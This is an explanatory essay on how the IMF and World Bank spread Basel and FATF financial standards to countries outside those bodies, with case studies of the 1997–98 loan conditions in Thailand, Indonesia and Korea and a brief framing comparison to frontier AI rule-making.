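# How the IMF and World Bank spread financial standards written by small groups of countries, and whether AI standards could spread the same way

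## Who writes financial standards, and what the IMF and World Bank can ask of countries

International financial standards are written rules on how governments should oversee banks, insurers, securities markets and payments. Small bodies of national officials write most of them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the rules for banks, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Each has a few dozen members but wants countries well beyond its membership to follow its rules. Since the late 1990s, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, both much larger organisations, have done a lot to spread those rules to other countries. The IMF lends to governments short of foreign currency and reviews its members' economies, and the World Bank lends for development.

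AI governance may face a similar problem. Companies in very few countries build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), and a small group of states could well write the first international rules for it. The history of financial standards is some evidence of how such rules reach other countries. Interpreting it requires knowing who holds the votes in the IMF and World Bank and what the two can demand of a government.

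### The Basel Committee and the FATF

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich industrial countries, founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974 after turmoil in currency and banking markets. The immediate shock was the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank. When regulators closed it, banks abroad had already paid it German marks and did not receive the dollars due in return. The Committee's first task was therefore to settle which country's supervisor oversees a bank's foreign branches.

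The Basel Committee later produced two sets of rules. The Basel capital accords govern how much capital, roughly the owners' money, an internationally active bank must hold against losses. The first accord, in 1988, set the minimum at 8 percent of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. The Basel Core Principles, first published in 1997, describe what powers a bank supervisor needs, when it should step in, and what it should expect of banks. There were originally 25 principles, and a 2012 revision increased them to 29. The Committee wrote them with non-member countries in mind. Finance ministers of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had asked in 1996 for effective supervision in all important markets, including emerging economies, and supervisors from outside the Group of Ten helped with the drafting.

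The G7 also created the FATF, in 1989. Its president told ministers in a speech (FATF, 2019) that it had begun with 16 members and a concern with the profits of drug trafficking and organised crime. Its standards, the FATF Recommendations, now cover much more. Under them, states should make money laundering a crime and require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The FATF worked under temporary mandates for thirty years, until ministers gave it an open-ended one in its *Mandate* (2019).

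Neither the Basel Committee nor the FATF rests on a treaty. A treaty binds a state in international law once the state has ratified it, and no state has ratified the Basel accords or the FATF Recommendations. Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. The charter is not a treaty either, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* points out, and the Committee has no legal personality. The FATF's mandate likewise creates no legal rights or obligations. Members of both bodies instead promise to put the standards into domestic law or practice and to let fellow members review how well they have done it. A Basel rule becomes law in a member country only when that country's legislature or regulator enacts it.

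Countries outside the two bodies have made no such promise. The table sets their membership beside that of the IMF.

| | Founded | Members | How it decides | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 1974 | 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Consensus | Charter without legal force |
| FATF | 1989 | 38 countries and jurisdictions, 2 regional organisations | Consensus | Mandate that creates no legal obligations |
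| IMF | 1944 | 191 countries | Weighted votes | Treaty |

The Basel figures come from the Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* and include the enlargements of 2009 and 2014, which brought in emerging economies. Digital Watch's *Financial Action Task Force* lists the FATF's two regional organisations as the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. Russia, one of the FATF's 38 countries, has been suspended since February 2023, and the FATF (2026) confirmed in June that the suspension still stands.

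Twenty-six states have their own seat on the Basel Committee and 37 have one in the FATF, not counting Hong Kong and the European Union, which are not IMF members. Roughly 165 IMF members therefore have no Basel seat and 154 have no FATF seat, though some have an indirect voice through a regional body. South Africa is the only African country with a seat on either.

Countries outside the standard-setting bodies can still give their views. Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda and Vietnam sit in the Basel Committee's consultative group, alongside the IMF and the World Bank. Nine regional bodies modelled on the FATF take part in its meetings, and together with the FATF they cover more than 200 jurisdictions. But only members make the decisions, and in the FATF these include decisions about non-members. The FATF keeps a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under its monitoring,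 and a "black list" of countries against which it calls for protective action. Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) explains that the 40 members decide every grey-listing and removal by consensus. In June 2026 they added two non-members, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq, to the grey list and removed two others, Algeria and Namibia.

The Basel Committee and the FATF had some influence over non-members, though neither could require them to do anything. The Basel Committee says that virtually every country with active international banks adopted its 1988 capital accord, and the FATF can make foreign banks wary of dealing with a country by listing it.

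### Who holds the votes in the IMF and the World Bank

Each IMF member country appoints a governor, usually its finance minister or central bank head. The IMF describes the Board of Governors, which normally meets once a year, as its highest decision-making body. An Executive Board of 25 directors, each elected by one country or a group of countries, handles daily business. The IMF's managing director chairs the Executive Board, which usually meets several times a week.

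A country's votes at the IMF depend mostly on its quota, the money it pays in, which broadly reflects the size of its economy. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains that the quota also determines a member's access to loans. The IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, divides 5.502 percent of all votes equally among members and gives each member another vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) in its quota. The United States provides 17.42 percent of quotas, which gives it 16.46 percent of all votes. Its equal share adds 0.03 percent, for a total of 16.49 percent, the same figure as in the Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*.

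Ethiopia shares one director with 16 other African countries, including Kenya, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Together the 17 have 1.40 percent of the votes, and a little over a third of those come from the portion divided equally among all members. The United States has almost twelve times as many votes as the 17 combined.

Most IMF decisions, including loans, need only a simple majority of the votes cast. More important ones need 70 or 85 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The United States is the only member with more than 15 percent of the votes, so only it can block an 85 percent decision by itself. Under the Articles, it can therefore veto changes to quotas, amendments to the treaty, new allocations of special drawing rights, sales of the IMF's gold and the expulsion of a member. It cannot veto a loan to a particular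 country or the contents of an IMF report on that country. However, the directors seldom count votes. They look for consensus, which gives US objections more weight than the country's share of the votes would suggest.

In 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50 percent increase in every member's quota, with no change in relative voting power. According to the IMF (2025), no increase takes effect until members holding at least 85 percent of quotas have consented, so the United States can veto the plan. The US Congress had still not approved it in April 2026, and the IMF has since given members until November to consent.

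A veto lets a member block decisions but not pass them. Researchers measure the power to pass decisions with a power index, which counts how often a member's votes would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites work by Leech which found that the United States has much more of this power than its share of votes implies. But the US index falls steeply as the required majority rises. When the required majority is 85 percent, any group of countries that together hold a little over 15 percent of the votes can also block a decision.

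The World Bank has a similar structure. The US holds 16.05 percent of votes in the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the Bank's original lending arm, and 9.56 percent in the arm that lends to the poorest countries, according to the World Bank's *United States* page. Amending the original arm's charter takes 85 percent of votes, so the US can block amendments there as well. China's share of the Bank is around 6 percent. The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply* reports that this is less than half of what the Bank's own economic formula would suggest.

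Countries also influence the IMF and World Bank through appointments and public pressure. *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF's Leadership Selection Process* (Ekeghe, 2026) describes the convention, followed since 1945, that a European heads the IMF and an American the World Bank. In spring 2026 members agreed for the first time on wording that calls for an open, merit-based choice of the IMF's head, though this does not by itself end the custom. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has pressed both institutions to drop work on climate, gender and social issues. *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that he believed they were moving towards his position. What the two institutions examine in a country therefore depends partly on the wishes of the US, their largest shareholder.

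### Surveillance, conditionality and technical assistance

The IMF and World Bank can bring a standard to a government's attention in several ways, and the main ones differ mostly in how easily the government can refuse.

Article IV surveillance is the IMF's regular review of each member's economy and policies, named after the article of the IMF's founding treaty that requires it. In most countries it happens every year. A staff team visits, questions the finance ministry and the central bank, and writes a report, which the Executive Board discusses. The member must consult with the IMF and provide the information the review needs, but it does not have to take the IMF's advice.

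A country can therefore refuse a review only by breaking the treaty. The IMF may respond by barring the member from borrowing, then suspending its voting rights, and finally expelling it. Czechoslovakia had to leave in 1954 after it withheld data. In practice the IMF has been patient. Argentina paid off its IMF debt in 2006, then went about ten years without a completed review, and never lost its vote. The IMF did censure it in 2013, but for inaccurate inflation and growth statistics, and lifted the censure in 2016 after a new government corrected them. A government that owes the IMF nothing and does not expect to borrow seems to risk mostly its reputation with investors if it refuses a review.

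Conditionality means the policy changes that a government must make to receive successive instalments of a loan. The IMF rarely pays out a large loan at once. It releases a first instalment, often after the government has taken some agreed steps, and then reviews progress before each further payment. Some conditions are numerical, such as a ceiling on the budget deficit. Others are reforms, which can introduce a financial standard. For example, a programme may require a new banking law by a certain date. If the government misses a condition, the IMF's Executive Board can waive it, accept a later date or hold back the money. The World Bank's policy loans are simpler, since the Bank pays after the government has completed the agreed measures.

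Any government can refuse conditions by not borrowing, or can abandon a programme halfway. A country with ample reserves loses little by doing so, but one that is weeks from being unable to pay for imports may lose other lenders' money as well as the IMF's, because creditor governments usually insist on an IMF programme before they reschedule a debt.

The tool also cannot be used on countries that do not need to borrow. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said in April 2026 that large economies such as Brazil and India need the IMF's surveillance but not its loans, according to *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026). Most of the countries that wrote the financial standards do not need IMF loans either.

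Technical assistance, which the IMF now calls capacity development, is advice, training and drafting help. A team may write a banking law with ministry lawyers or teach bank inspectors how to assess a bank's loans. Donor countries often pay for this work. A government has to request the assistance, and under the IMF's treaty it imposes no obligation on a member country without that country's consent. A government that refuses loses only the help, though that loss can be serious for a small state with few qualified supervisors. A government is also less free to refuse once a loan programme sets a deadline for the law it needs help with.

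None of these instruments is in itself an assessment of how well a country meets a standard. An Article IV team can judge that a country's banks are fragile without assessing its supervisor against the Core Principles, and a supervisor can score well against them in a year when its banks are in trouble. A loan condition can require a reform that appears in no international standard.

### Rules without reach, and reach without rules

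By the mid-1990s, the small groups of countries that wrote financial standards had detailed rules but no authority over other countries. The IMF and World Bank had nearly every state as a member and several ways to put pressure on governments, but few financial rules of their own. The IMF's treaty covers exchange rates and restrictions on payments, but not how supervisors should examine banks or how banks should check their customers. The two institutions adopted a common list of twelve areas of standards only after the Asian crisis of 1997–98, and most of those standards were written by other bodies. Although the standards were not legally binding, almost every country came to be measured against them.

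*The Basel Committee and Global Governance* (2024) describes one view of such cases, which is that authority over international rules has moved from direct dealings between states to other arenas. The main objection is that governments end up answering for rules they had no part in writing, and that these rules may suit richer countries' banks better than their own. The main defence is that a bank failure or a laundering centre in one country harms others, that experts can agree on rules faster in a small group, and that each government remains free to adopt the rules or not. The last point is the most doubtful, because a country whose reserves are about to run out is much less free to refuse than Brazil is.

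## Loan conditions on banks in Thailand, Indonesia and Korea, 1997–98

Between August and December 1997, the governments of Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea, which were running out of foreign currency, turned to the IMF for loans. Each government negotiated its commitments with IMF staff and set them out in a letter of intent to the IMF's managing director. All three promised to close or repair weak banks and to tighten the rules for the rest. Indonesia and Korea also explicitly promised to follow Basel standards. None of the three had a seat on the Basel Committee at the time.

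In all three countries, banks and companies had taken out short-term dollar loans and used the money at home. By mid-1997 Indonesia owed $33 billion in short-term foreign debt, and Thailand owed $38 billion, $30 billion of it through banks. When the currencies fell, these debts grew in local-currency terms, and foreign lenders became reluctant to renew them.

Three kinds of bank rule recur in the letters. Capital rules set a minimum capital ratio, as the Basel accords do. Loan classification rules specify when a bank must classify a loan as bad, and provisioning rules specify how much it must then set aside against the loss. For example, a bank that reports capital of 90 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000 has a capital ratio of 9 percent. If stricter classification forces it to set aside another 30, its capital falls to 60 and its risk-weighted assets to about 970. The ratio drops to 6.2 percent,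 below the Basel minimum of 8 percent. A capital requirement is therefore of little use without strict rules on bad loans, and all three programmes dealt with both.

### How the IMF tied payments to reforms

Under the three loans, which were stand-by arrangements, the IMF had four ways of linking a reform to an instalment:

- A prior action is a step that the government takes before the Executive Board approves the loan or the next instalment.
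- A performance criterion is a target with a date. If the government misses it, the next instalment stops unless the Board grants a waiver. In 1997 these targets could be structural, such as passing a law, as well as numerical.
- A structural benchmark is a dated reform that the IMF uses to judge progress. Missing one does not stop a payment automatically.
- A review is the Board's check on the whole programme before a further payment.

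The letters also contained many promises without that label. A government that broke one could expect questions at the next review, but it did not need a waiver.

The IMF's Board made SDR 1.2 billion available to Thailand at the start of the loan programme. It reviewed the programme on 8 December 1997 and then released another SDR 600 million, about $810 million, according to the IMF (2015). The managing director, Michel Camdessus, singled out Thailand's progress in restructuring its financial sector when he announced the payment.

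### Thailand

Thailand asked the IMF for SDR 2.9 billion (about $3.9 billion), five times its quota, in a letter of 14 August 1997 that the IMF published. The Board approved the loan within a week, and other Asian countries and financial institutions added $12.7 billion, according to RFE/RL's *Economic Lessons From The Asian Tiger* (1997).

The weakest lenders were finance companies, which took money from the public and from abroad but lacked full banking licences. The Thai authorities had suspended 16 of them in late June and another 42 in early August, before the letter went to Washington. On 8 December, the day of the Board's review, they announced that 56 of the 58 would close permanently.

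The IMF's *Box 1. Financial Sector Restructuring*, an attachment to the letter, lists the immediate measures. Three of them were performance criteria. The government had until 30 September to cap deposit interest rates, so that weak banks could not outbid sound ones. A state rescue fund had until 15 November to take over any severely undercapitalised institution that could not raise its capital to the legal minimum. The government had until 31 December to let banks deduct the provisions required by the central bank from their taxable income. Banks also had to start making provisions under stricter classification rules, and without the deduction they would have paid tax on money they had already lost.

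The IMF's *Box 2. Financial Sector Restructuring* lists changes to the law under longer-term measures, most of which have no dates. Thailand would amend its banking laws to require the supervisor to write down a bank's capital when its assets lost value, and to intervene when capital and reserves fell below 2 percent of risk-weighted assets. It would also protect officials from lawsuits when they took control of a bank. These provisions reduced the supervisor's freedom to do nothing when a well-connected bank wanted to be left alone.

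Neither the August letter nor its two boxes mention the Basel Committee, which published its final Core Principles only in September 1997. Later Thai commitments referred to international standards in general terms. In *Thailand Financial Restructuring*, the authorities said new classification and provisioning rules would "gradually" bring the sector in line with such standards, and the programme treated 2000 as the target year.

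The timetable worked better for emergency steps than for laws. The Thai government reported in May 1998 that it had met every performance criterion for the end of March. A later timetable published by the IMF required the cabinet to approve drafts of new central bank, banking and finance company acts by the end of 1998. The IMF could hold the cabinet to that date, but parliament did not pass a new banking law until 2008, years after the programme ended.

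### Indonesia

The Government of Indonesia (1997) sent its letter on 31 October, asking for SDR 7.3 billion (about $10 billion) over three years. It closed 16 banks the next day, though the letter already describes the closures in the past tense. The IMF's Board approved the loan on 5 November, so the closures had the effect of a prior action. Depositors would get back up to 20 million rupiah each per bank, roughly $6,000 at the programme's exchange rate. The government guaranteed none of the banks' other debts.

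For the banks that remained, Indonesia promised in the letter to strengthen its regulations and their enforcement "in line with the Basle Committee's Core Principles of banking supervision". By the end of 1997, Bank Indonesia, the central bank, would change how banks reported their foreign-currency exposure. Banks would have to classify loans by the borrower's future capacity to repay, rather than by repayment history alone, and the government would tighten provisioning rules by the end of March 1998.

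Bank Indonesia would also strictly enforce its existing instruction that banks reach a capital ratio of 9 percent by the end of 1997 and 12 percent by the end of 2001, both above the Basel minimum. In 1998, with much of the banking system insolvent, it lowered the required ratio to 4 percent and gave banks until the end of 2001 to get back to 8 percent.

Most of this was not directly tied to payments. An annex to the letter lists nine structural measures with deadlines up to April 1998, and only five were performance criteria. Two of the five concerned banks. Bank Indonesia had to close any bank under special supervision that failed to produce an acceptable rescue plan, and the state-owned banks had to agree to numerical targets. The other three dealt with government procurement, fuel prices and electricity prices. The annex does not mention the Core Principles, so Indonesia could have broken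 its promise about them without needing a waiver, although the IMF was to look closely at bank restructuring in its first review.

The IMF delayed payment to Indonesia. Under the letter, the first review was due by 15 March 1998. That winter the government and the IMF disagreed over slow reforms and President Suharto's interest in pegging the rupiah to the dollar through a currency board, and the IMF did not pay the next instalment until May. By June a table published by the IMF marked the 16 bank closures, the new managers and the payments to small depositors as "Done".

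### Korea

Korea's negotiations were the fastest of the three. The IMF's team had left Washington only ten days before Stanley Fischer, the IMF's first deputy managing director, described the agreement on 5 December in a press conference published by the IMF. The Board had approved SDR 15.5 billion, about $21 billion, on 4 December. On 2 December, Korea had suspended nine insolvent merchant banks, which borrowed heavily abroad for short terms and lent to Korean companies. It suspended five more later that month, according to *Broad-Based Capital Injections*.

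The agreement did not stop foreign banks from withdrawing their money. On 24 December Korea sent a second letter with stronger measures and earlier dates, and asked for an extra payment on 30 December. The IMF (1997) announced on 24 December that it would activate additional support. Korea was close to default when it agreed to the extra commitments in exchange for the extra money.

The Korean government revoked the licences of ten merchant banks on 30 January 1998. The remaining 20 had to submit new plans, and those that passed had to reach a capital ratio of 4 percent by the end of March, 6 percent by the end of June and 8 percent by June 1999. The letter of 7 February published by the IMF lists completing this evaluation and suspending the banks that failed it as a performance criterion for 31 March. The state also took over two large commercial banks, Korea First Bank and Seoul Bank,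 and ended up owning 94 percent of their capital. According to *Ad Hoc Capital Injections*, the IMF thought this fell short of its timetable because the government had nationalised the banks instead of closing or selling them.

The Government of Korea's *Korea Letter of Intent, May 2, 1998* (1998) set out the new rules on bad loans. The regulator would draft rules to bring Korea "closer to international best practice as expressed in the Basle Committee's Core Principles". Banks would have to classify any loan more than 90 days overdue as substandard or worse and set aside 2 percent against loans in the milder "precautionary" category. They could no longer count provisions against bad loans as capital. Some of these rules would start only in 1999 or 2000, probably because banks that were short of capital could not meet them all at once.

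### What happened to Korean banks below the Basel minimum

The requirement that commercial banks meet the Basel capital ratio is the best example of a loan programme bringing a standard written by a small group of countries into national policy. It began as a general policy in the IMF's *Press Release No. 97/55* (1997), which describes a plan to restructure and recapitalise all banks that failed to meet the Basel Committee's capital standards. The Government of Korea's *Korea Letter of Intent, December 24, 1997* (1997) then committed the authorities to require plans, by 15 May 1998, from "all commercial banks not meeting Basle capital standards as of March 31, 1998".

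The letter of 7 February moved the test forward to the ratios at the end of 1997. It also closed a loophole by requiring banks to calculate their ratios "based on full provisioning", after setting aside money for all their bad loans. A bank below 8 percent had to submit a plan by 30 April to reach that level within six months to two years, naming the sources of its new capital. The authorities had to finish assessing the plans by 30 June. This deadline was a structural performance criterion, so Korea would have needed a waiver to receive the next instalment if the authorities had missed it. The IMF thus made its lending conditional on the assessment of the plans, but not on the banks reaching 8 percent.

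Korea needed an authority able to make that decision, but several bodies had shared the supervision of its financial firms. In the December letter, the government promised to enact a bill by 30 December that would consolidate bank supervision and make it much stronger. The National Assembly passed it on 29 December. The legislation brought financial supervision together in a new Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC) as part of the IMF programme (Kulam 2020). The commission began work in April 1998, and the separate supervisory agencies merged into its operating arm, the Financial Supervisory Service, on 1 January 1999.

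A Korean presidential commission had proposed a similar reform earlier in 1997, before the IMF asked for it, but the Assembly failed to pass it in November. Officials therefore had a bill ready, and the loan deadline helped them get it past the opponents who had blocked it a month before. This is weaker evidence of outside pressure than a law written in Washington would be, but it is good evidence that a deadline can settle a domestic dispute.

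Twelve banks fell below 8 percent, not counting the two that the state had already taken over. Accounting firms examined their plans using criteria that the FSC had agreed with the World Bank. A committee of 12 outside experts then advised the FSC, which announced its decisions on 29 June, one day before the deadline. FSC (1998) lists the results:

| Decision | Banks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
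| Approved | None | |
| Approved with conditions | Cho Hung, Commercial Bank of Korea, Hanil, Korea Exchange, Peace, Kangwon, Chungbuk | New plan by the end of July, with new managers and fresh capital |
| Rejected | Dong Hwa, Dongnam, Dae Dong, Chung Chong, Kyungki | Closure, with business passing to five stronger banks |

The expert committee had wanted to reject Peace Bank's plan as well. But the bank's assets still exceeded its liabilities, so under Korean law the FSC could not treat it as beyond rescue and gave it conditional approval. Domestic law limited how the commission could act on a bank's Basel ratio, even during a crisis programme.

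The five closed banks were small. Korea had 26 banks, and these five held 7.3 percent of all bank loans, according to The Independent's *South Korea shuts down ailing banks* (1998). Banks with capital ratios above 9 percent at the end of 1997 took over their business. To protect those ratios, the state promised the buyers fresh capital and covered the gap between the good assets and the liabilities they took over. Under the FSC's *Finalization of P&A Terms and Conditions* (1998), the buyers could also sell back any asset that turned bad within six months. The closures shifted much of the cost of meeting the standard to Korean taxpayers.

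The surviving weak banks had a later and more flexible deadline. In a November 1998 memorandum, the Korean government gave them until March 1999 to reach 6 percent and until March 2000 to reach 8 percent. Regional banks with no international business had until the end of 2000. Several of the seven conditionally approved banks merged before their final deadlines. Commercial Bank and Hanil formed Hanvit Bank, and Cho Hung absorbed Kangwon and Chungbuk. In the same memorandum, the government promised to make the FSC more independent, "consistent with the Basle Committee's 25 core principles".

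The Basel Committee supplied the capital ratio and the method for calculating it, but had no part in any of these decisions. The IMF lent the money and set the deadline, the World Bank helped with the criteria, and a Korean authority closed the banks using its powers under Korean law.

### How many conditions there were

Bank reform was only part of the programmes. Morris Goldstein, an economist and former IMF official, counted their structural conditions, including reforms to trade, competition and state companies as well as banking, in *IMF Structural Conditionality: How Much Is Too Much?* (2001). The last row of the table gives his counts.

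| | Thailand | Indonesia | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of intent | 14 August 1997 | 31 October 1997 | 3 December 1997 |
| Loan | SDR 2.9 billion | SDR 7.3 billion | SDR 15.5 billion |
| Suspended or closed around the start | 58 finance companies | 16 banks | 9 merchant banks |
| Main capital rule | Takeover of banks that could not reach the legal minimum | 9 percent by end-1997, 12 percent by end-2001 | Rescue plan for every bank below 8 percent |
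| Basel standards named | None in the first letter | Core Principles | Capital standards, then Core Principles |
| Structural conditions (Goldstein) | 73 | 140 | 94 |

These totals count every structural commitment that Goldstein found, but missing most of them would not by itself have stopped a payment. Korea's letter of February 1998 contained dozens of dated measures but only five structural performance criteria for the first half of the year. Four concerned the repair or supervision of banks, and the fifth was to let foreign banks and brokers set up subsidiaries. The totals show how much the governments had to negotiate and report on, but they overstate what the IMF could directly enforce.

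### Whether bank reform belonged in the loans

Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist who had advised President Reagan, made the best-known criticism in *Refocusing the IMF* (1998). He thought that Korea had a sound economy and was short of cash rather than insolvent, so it mainly needed a bridging loan and a deal with foreign banks to renew its debts. He objected that the IMF had instead used the emergency to demand changes to labour law, trade and company structure, which he thought should be left to Korea's own political system.

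Feldstein proposed three tests for any condition. Does the country need the reform to regain access to international capital markets? Is the reform a technical matter that does not interfere unnecessarily with a sovereign government? Would the IMF demand the same change of a large European country with the same policy? The last test is directly relevant to financial standards because the countries that wrote them seldom borrow from the IMF.

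Fischer replied in *In Defense of the IMF* (1998) that Feldstein had left out the most important test, whether a programme dealt with the causes of the crisis. In all three countries, those causes included weak banks, poor supervision and close ties between banks, companies and governments. He argued that if the IMF had lent money without addressing these problems, investors would not have come back, or the same crisis would have returned.

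The Korean evidence partly supports both Feldstein and Fischer. In Feldstein's favour, the panic eased after foreign banks agreed in December and January to renew their short-term loans, months before the FSC ruled on any commercial bank. A promise of reform may have helped persuade the foreign banks, but the reform itself came too late to influence them. Fischer could point out that 14 of the 26 commercial banks needed either a rescue plan or a state takeover. But the authorities measured those banks' capital at the end of 1997, after the won had collapsed and many borrowers had failed. The crisis caused some of their weakness, so the count cannot show how weak they were before it.

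The two men disagreed less about bank reforms than about the other loan conditions. A requirement to close an insolvent merchant bank passes Feldstein's first test fairly easily, but Indonesia's promises to free garlic imports and end cement price controls do not, however sensible they may have been. The Core Principles fall in between, because better supervision does little to stop a run that is already under way but can make the next one less likely.

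Steven Radelet and Jeffrey Sachs, also at Harvard, criticized the timing of the bank closures. They argued in 1998 that closing banks abruptly had made the panic worse, and Indonesia was their strongest case. In their view, a supervisor could be right to close a bank but still do it at a disastrous time.

### The Indonesian closures and the 2003 evaluation

Senior IMF staff soon admitted in a confidential report that two of the fund's demands on Indonesia had clashed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Errors Made in Indonesia Policy, IMF Concedes*. Indonesia had raised interest rates and closed 16 banks at the same time, and together these steps squeezed healthy banks as well and set off a new flight of capital.

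In 2003, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the Executive Board rather than the managing director, evaluated the programmes in Indonesia, Korea and Brazil. Indonesia had the worst outcome of the three. Its output fell by 13 percent in 1998, and growth averaged only a little over 3 percent a year from 1999 to 2002.

The evaluators found the strategy for the banking system incomplete and poorly explained, but they did not conclude that the 16 banks should have stayed open. Depositors knew that other banks were just as weak but not how the authorities had chosen the 16, and the guarantee covered only small deposits, so many moved their money to state-owned or foreign banks. Politics made things worse. One of President Suharto's sons, who owned part of a closed bank, was soon back in business through another one, which showed the public that the new rules did not apply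 equally.

The evaluators also criticised the long list of structural reforms that Indonesia accepted in January 1998. Many had little to do with stopping the crisis, and they drew attention away from the banks and companies' foreign debts. The evaluators found that IMF staff had spotted the weakness of Indonesian banks before the crisis but had underestimated what it could do to the economy.

The evaluators were more favourable on Korea. They blamed the failure of the first programme largely on doubts about its financing. About $20 billion of the announced package was a reserve from other governments, and investors did not believe that Korea could readily use it. The country stabilised once creditor governments pressed their banks to renew the loans. The evaluators saw a good case for the financial reforms, but not for including some of the trade measures in the emergency programme. They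 recommended that the IMF not use a crisis to push through long-delayed reforms that are not critical to solving it or to preventing another.

The authorities in both countries acted quickly when loans depended on meeting a deadline, but this helped only where they had a credible plan for the banks that stayed open. Andrew Walter's research suggests that in quieter years supervisors often applied the new rules only superficially.

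### What the 2002 guidelines changed

The IMF's Executive Board adopted new Guidelines on Conditionality in September 2002, replacing those from 1979. The main change was a stricter test of necessity, under which the IMF may set a condition only if it is critical to the programme's goals or to monitoring the programme, or if the IMF's treaty requires it. Staff should also keep the number of conditions down, fit them to the country and make sure that the government itself supports the programme.

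Much of this answers Feldstein's complaint, but it is less help to a government that objects specifically to Basel rules. Under the guidelines, conditions will normally fall within a few core areas, including the financial system. Staff must still show that the programme depends on a bank-supervision law, but they need less justification for it than for a reform outside the core areas, such as opening a farm market.

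In 2009 the IMF went further and abolished structural performance criteria, so Korea's deadline of 30 June 1998 could not be set as one today. A government that misses a date for a banking law no longer needs a formal waiver. Instead, the Board considers the delay when it reviews the programme as a whole. Staff can still ask for the law as a prior action, which remains the strongest tool because the IMF releases no money until the government has taken the step.

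The IMF has reviewed its use of loan conditions several times since. A review completed in 2019 found that about three-quarters of recent programmes had succeeded at least partly, but that their growth forecasts had often been too optimistic and the number of structural conditions had risen again. It left the 2002 guidelines in place. The current review of programme design and conditionality examines the same issues for later loans. These reviews do not change the terms of existing loans, and the guidelines change only if the Board amends them.

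Recent IMF loans still require bank-supervision reforms. Ukraine's programme of March 2023, for example, included a structural benchmark for the central bank to adopt a new method of assessing risks at individual banks, to help it decide where to concentrate its supervision. Under its programme of the same month, Sri Lanka committed to examining the quality of banks' assets and revising the banking law. Both governments had lost access to ordinary market borrowing, as Korea nearly had in December 1997.

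## How twelve sets of standards became the yardstick after the Asian crisis

The loan programmes of 1997 brought Basel standards only to countries that had already run short of foreign currency. In 1998 the G7 governments began looking for a way to check countries' financial rules before a crisis, whether or not those countries were borrowing from the IMF. By November 2002, officials had settled on twelve policy areas, and the IMF and World Bank were reporting on how well countries met the standards in them. The two institutions call this programme the Standards and Codes Initiative. Small groups of governments made most of the choices, and other countries had a formal say only late in the process.

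### From the G22 to the Financial Stability Forum

In April 1998, finance ministers and central bank governors from 22 economies met in Washington to discuss the crisis. This group, the G22, consisted of the G7 and 15 others, including Thailand, Indonesia, Korea, China, India and Brazil. South Africa was the only African member. The ministers set up three working groups, on transparency, national financial systems and crisis management. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, published the groups' reports in October. According to the BIS's *Reports on the International Financial Architecture*, each group had officials from developed and emerging economies and also sought the views of countries not represented on it.

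The BIS's *Summary of Reports on the International Financial Architecture* (1998) includes a proposal for the IMF to prepare a "Transparency Report" on each economy. Australia's Task Force on International Financial Reform suggested that Australia could go first and give other countries a format to follow.

The G7 then took the lead. On 30 October 1998, its finance ministers and central bank governors promised to follow the IMF's code on fiscal transparency and called on all countries active in global capital markets to comply with international codes and standards. They also asked the IMF to monitor compliance as part of Article IV surveillance and to publish the results for each member country. The G7 could not give the IMF orders, but its members held more than 40 percent of the votes there. On the same day, their executive directors sent the rest of the IMF's Board a joint memorandum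 proposing priorities for its work (Herman 1998, *Group-Of-Seven Financial Reform Initiative*).

The ministers had also asked Hans Tietmeyer, the president of the German central bank, to consult international bodies about closer cooperation. This led the G7 to create the Financial Stability Forum in February 1999, where finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres met with international institutions. The economist Benu Schneider (2002), in *Issues in Implementing Standards and Codes*, counted its 40 seats:

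- Each G7 country had three, for its treasury, central bank and supervisory agency, making 21 in all.
- Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Singapore had one each.
- The IMF and the World Bank had two each, and the BIS and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had one each.
- International groups of regulators and central bank experts, including the Basel Committee, had eight.
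- The chairman, Andrew Crockett, had the last.

Thailand, Indonesia and Korea, whose crises had prompted the effort, were not members of the Forum. A few developing countries took part in its working groups without being members.

The Forum collected more than 60 standards and singled out twelve as essential for financial stability. In September 1999 it also set up a task force on how to get countries to follow them. The task force recommended combining pressure from investors with incentives from governments and international institutions.

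### The first reports and the Boards' decision

In January 1999, before the Forum had produced its list, the IMF began a pilot in which staff wrote short assessments of how far a country met a standard. These became known as Reports on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSCs). Each report, or each "module" of a longer one, covers a single area. In September 1999 the IMF's Executive Board agreed that other institutions could lead on subjects they knew better. The World Bank then took on corporate governance, accounting, auditing and insolvency.

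By 4 December 2000 the two institutions had produced 83 modules for 32 countries, according to the IMF's *Assessing the Implementation of Standards* (2001). Bank supervision, fiscal transparency and monetary transparency accounted for 18 modules each. More and more of the financial reports came from the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), which the IMF and World Bank started in 1999 to examine countries' whole financial systems. The FSAP mainly assesses whether the system is stable, while a ROSC covers whether the country follows a particular standard.

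The IMF's Board formally considered the list on 29 January 2001. Its 24 directors represented nearly every country, so governments without a seat on the Forum now had some say. But the Forum had already made its selection, and staff had been writing reports for two years. The IMF and World Bank Boards each recognised eleven of the Forum's twelve areas. In November 2002 they added the twelfth, on money laundering and the financing of terrorism.

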